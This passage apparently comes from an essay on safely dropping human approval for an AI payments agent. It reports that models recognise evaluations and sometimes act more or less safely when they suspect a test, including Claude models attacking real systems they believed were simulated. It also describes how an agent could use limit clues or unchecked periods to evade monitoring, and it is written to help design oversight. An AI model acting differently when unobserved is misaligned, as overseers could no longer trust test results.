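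Partial clues can undo this, because the agent can behave well until it sees something that is common in real use but never appears in a test. More tests won't reveal that behaviour. The $500 limit creates such a clue, since the first invoice for $5,000 shows the agent that the test is over. A cap on each payment therefore protects the firm's money but also helps the agent recognise the test.

#### What current models do

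Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. However, models that can tell the difference when asked may not do so unprompted.

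Evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is weaker. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the other hazardous tasks. Two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. The gap may exist only because more blatant hazards were easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. In one run, a model wrote that the right answer in a simulated evaluation might be to refuse, and then did the dangerous thing.

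Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude models attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated.

Testers also cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) separately measured what models represent internally about being tested, what they write about it, and how their behaviour changes when researchers manipulate the internal signal. They found that evaluators have to account for differences among the three. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

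#### Disguising and varying the test

One response is to make tests harder to recognise, and a bounded-damage experiment has an advantage here because its payments and suppliers are real. The firm can strengthen this advantage by mixing the released payments at random into the ordinary ones, so that the agent never learns which payments a person will check. It should withhold that information rather than lie to the agent, because a false statement about the models' surroundings may have misled them in Anthropic's tests.

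Random checks can also continue after the firm stops requiring approval, so that a patient agent has no safe moment to wait for. If staff check a random 2 percent of payments, or 200 a month, an agent that misdirects 50 a month would have a 64 percent chance of being caught in the first month and a 95 percent chance within three. This works only if the staff can recognise a bad payment. The checks would also come too late if the agent took everything in a single day, so the firm still needs a hard limit on daily payments after the test.

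### Restore, repeat, widen or lift

Before the first payment goes out, the firm should write down what it will do in response to each possible result, because people who already know the result can usually find a rule to fit it. These thresholds would suit the payments test.

| Result after follow-up | Decision |
|---|---|
| Four or more bad payments, a leak of bank details, or a limit that failed | Restore approval |
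| One to three bad payments | Find the cause, then repeat the test |
| No bad payments in 200 | Widen the test by 400 payments, in stages |
| No bad payments in 600 | Lift approval for payments like those tested |

The thresholds are based on the break-even failure rate for dropping approval, which is 0.5 percent. At that rate, 200 payments would include one bad payment on average, and would include four or more only about 2 percent of the time. Four bad payments are therefore strong evidence that the agent costs more than it saves.

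Repeating a test until the agent passes is misleading. An agent that misdirects one payment in 100 has a 13 percent chance of passing once, but a 51 percent chance of passing at least one of five attempts. If the firm has changed nothing between attempts, it should count the payments from all of them together. If it has repaired the agent, it should restart the count, because the earlier payments came from a different agent.

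A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent that misdirects one payment in 1,000 is well worth using, yet it has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 600 payments. If the firm instead lengthens the test to 950 payments and allows one failure, it can still rule out failure rates above 0.5 percent, and this agent's chance of passing rises from 55 to 75 percent.

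Whoever sets the thresholds should also specify which evidence is needed before anyone decides. Norway let all gyms reopen on 15 June 2020, under the precautions used in the trial. Helsingen and colleagues had their virus test results by then, but they did not mail out the antibody kits until nine days later. Reopening before the antibody results came back was defensible only if no result could have led the government to close the gyms again.

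### When a temporary waiver becomes permanent

A restriction can also disappear without anyone deciding it was unnecessary. While it is suspended, companies hire staff and sign contracts assuming it will not return, so restoring it becomes costly. The American vehicle exemptions and the long waivers in the SANDBOX Act carry this risk, whereas Vietnam's sandbox certificates give no right to deploy the product afterwards.

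If a test shows that a rule is useless, the rule should be repealed, so some waivers ought to become permanent. The number of lasting waivers would therefore not show whether the system works. A regulator would need to know how many of them met a threshold set in advance and how many continued without meeting one.

Research on financial sandboxes does little to show whether a suspended rule was needed, because it has mostly measured whether firms raised money and entered the market, and seldom whether customers were harmed. Investors may back a firm because a regulator selected it, and a product can attract money and customers while harming some of those customers. To judge whether the rule was needed, a regulator would have to compare losses and complaints among the firm's customers with those of similar customers whom the rule still protected, and would need enough customers to detect rare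 harms. If a sandbox has 500 customers and records no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or 6,000 people if the product later reached a million.
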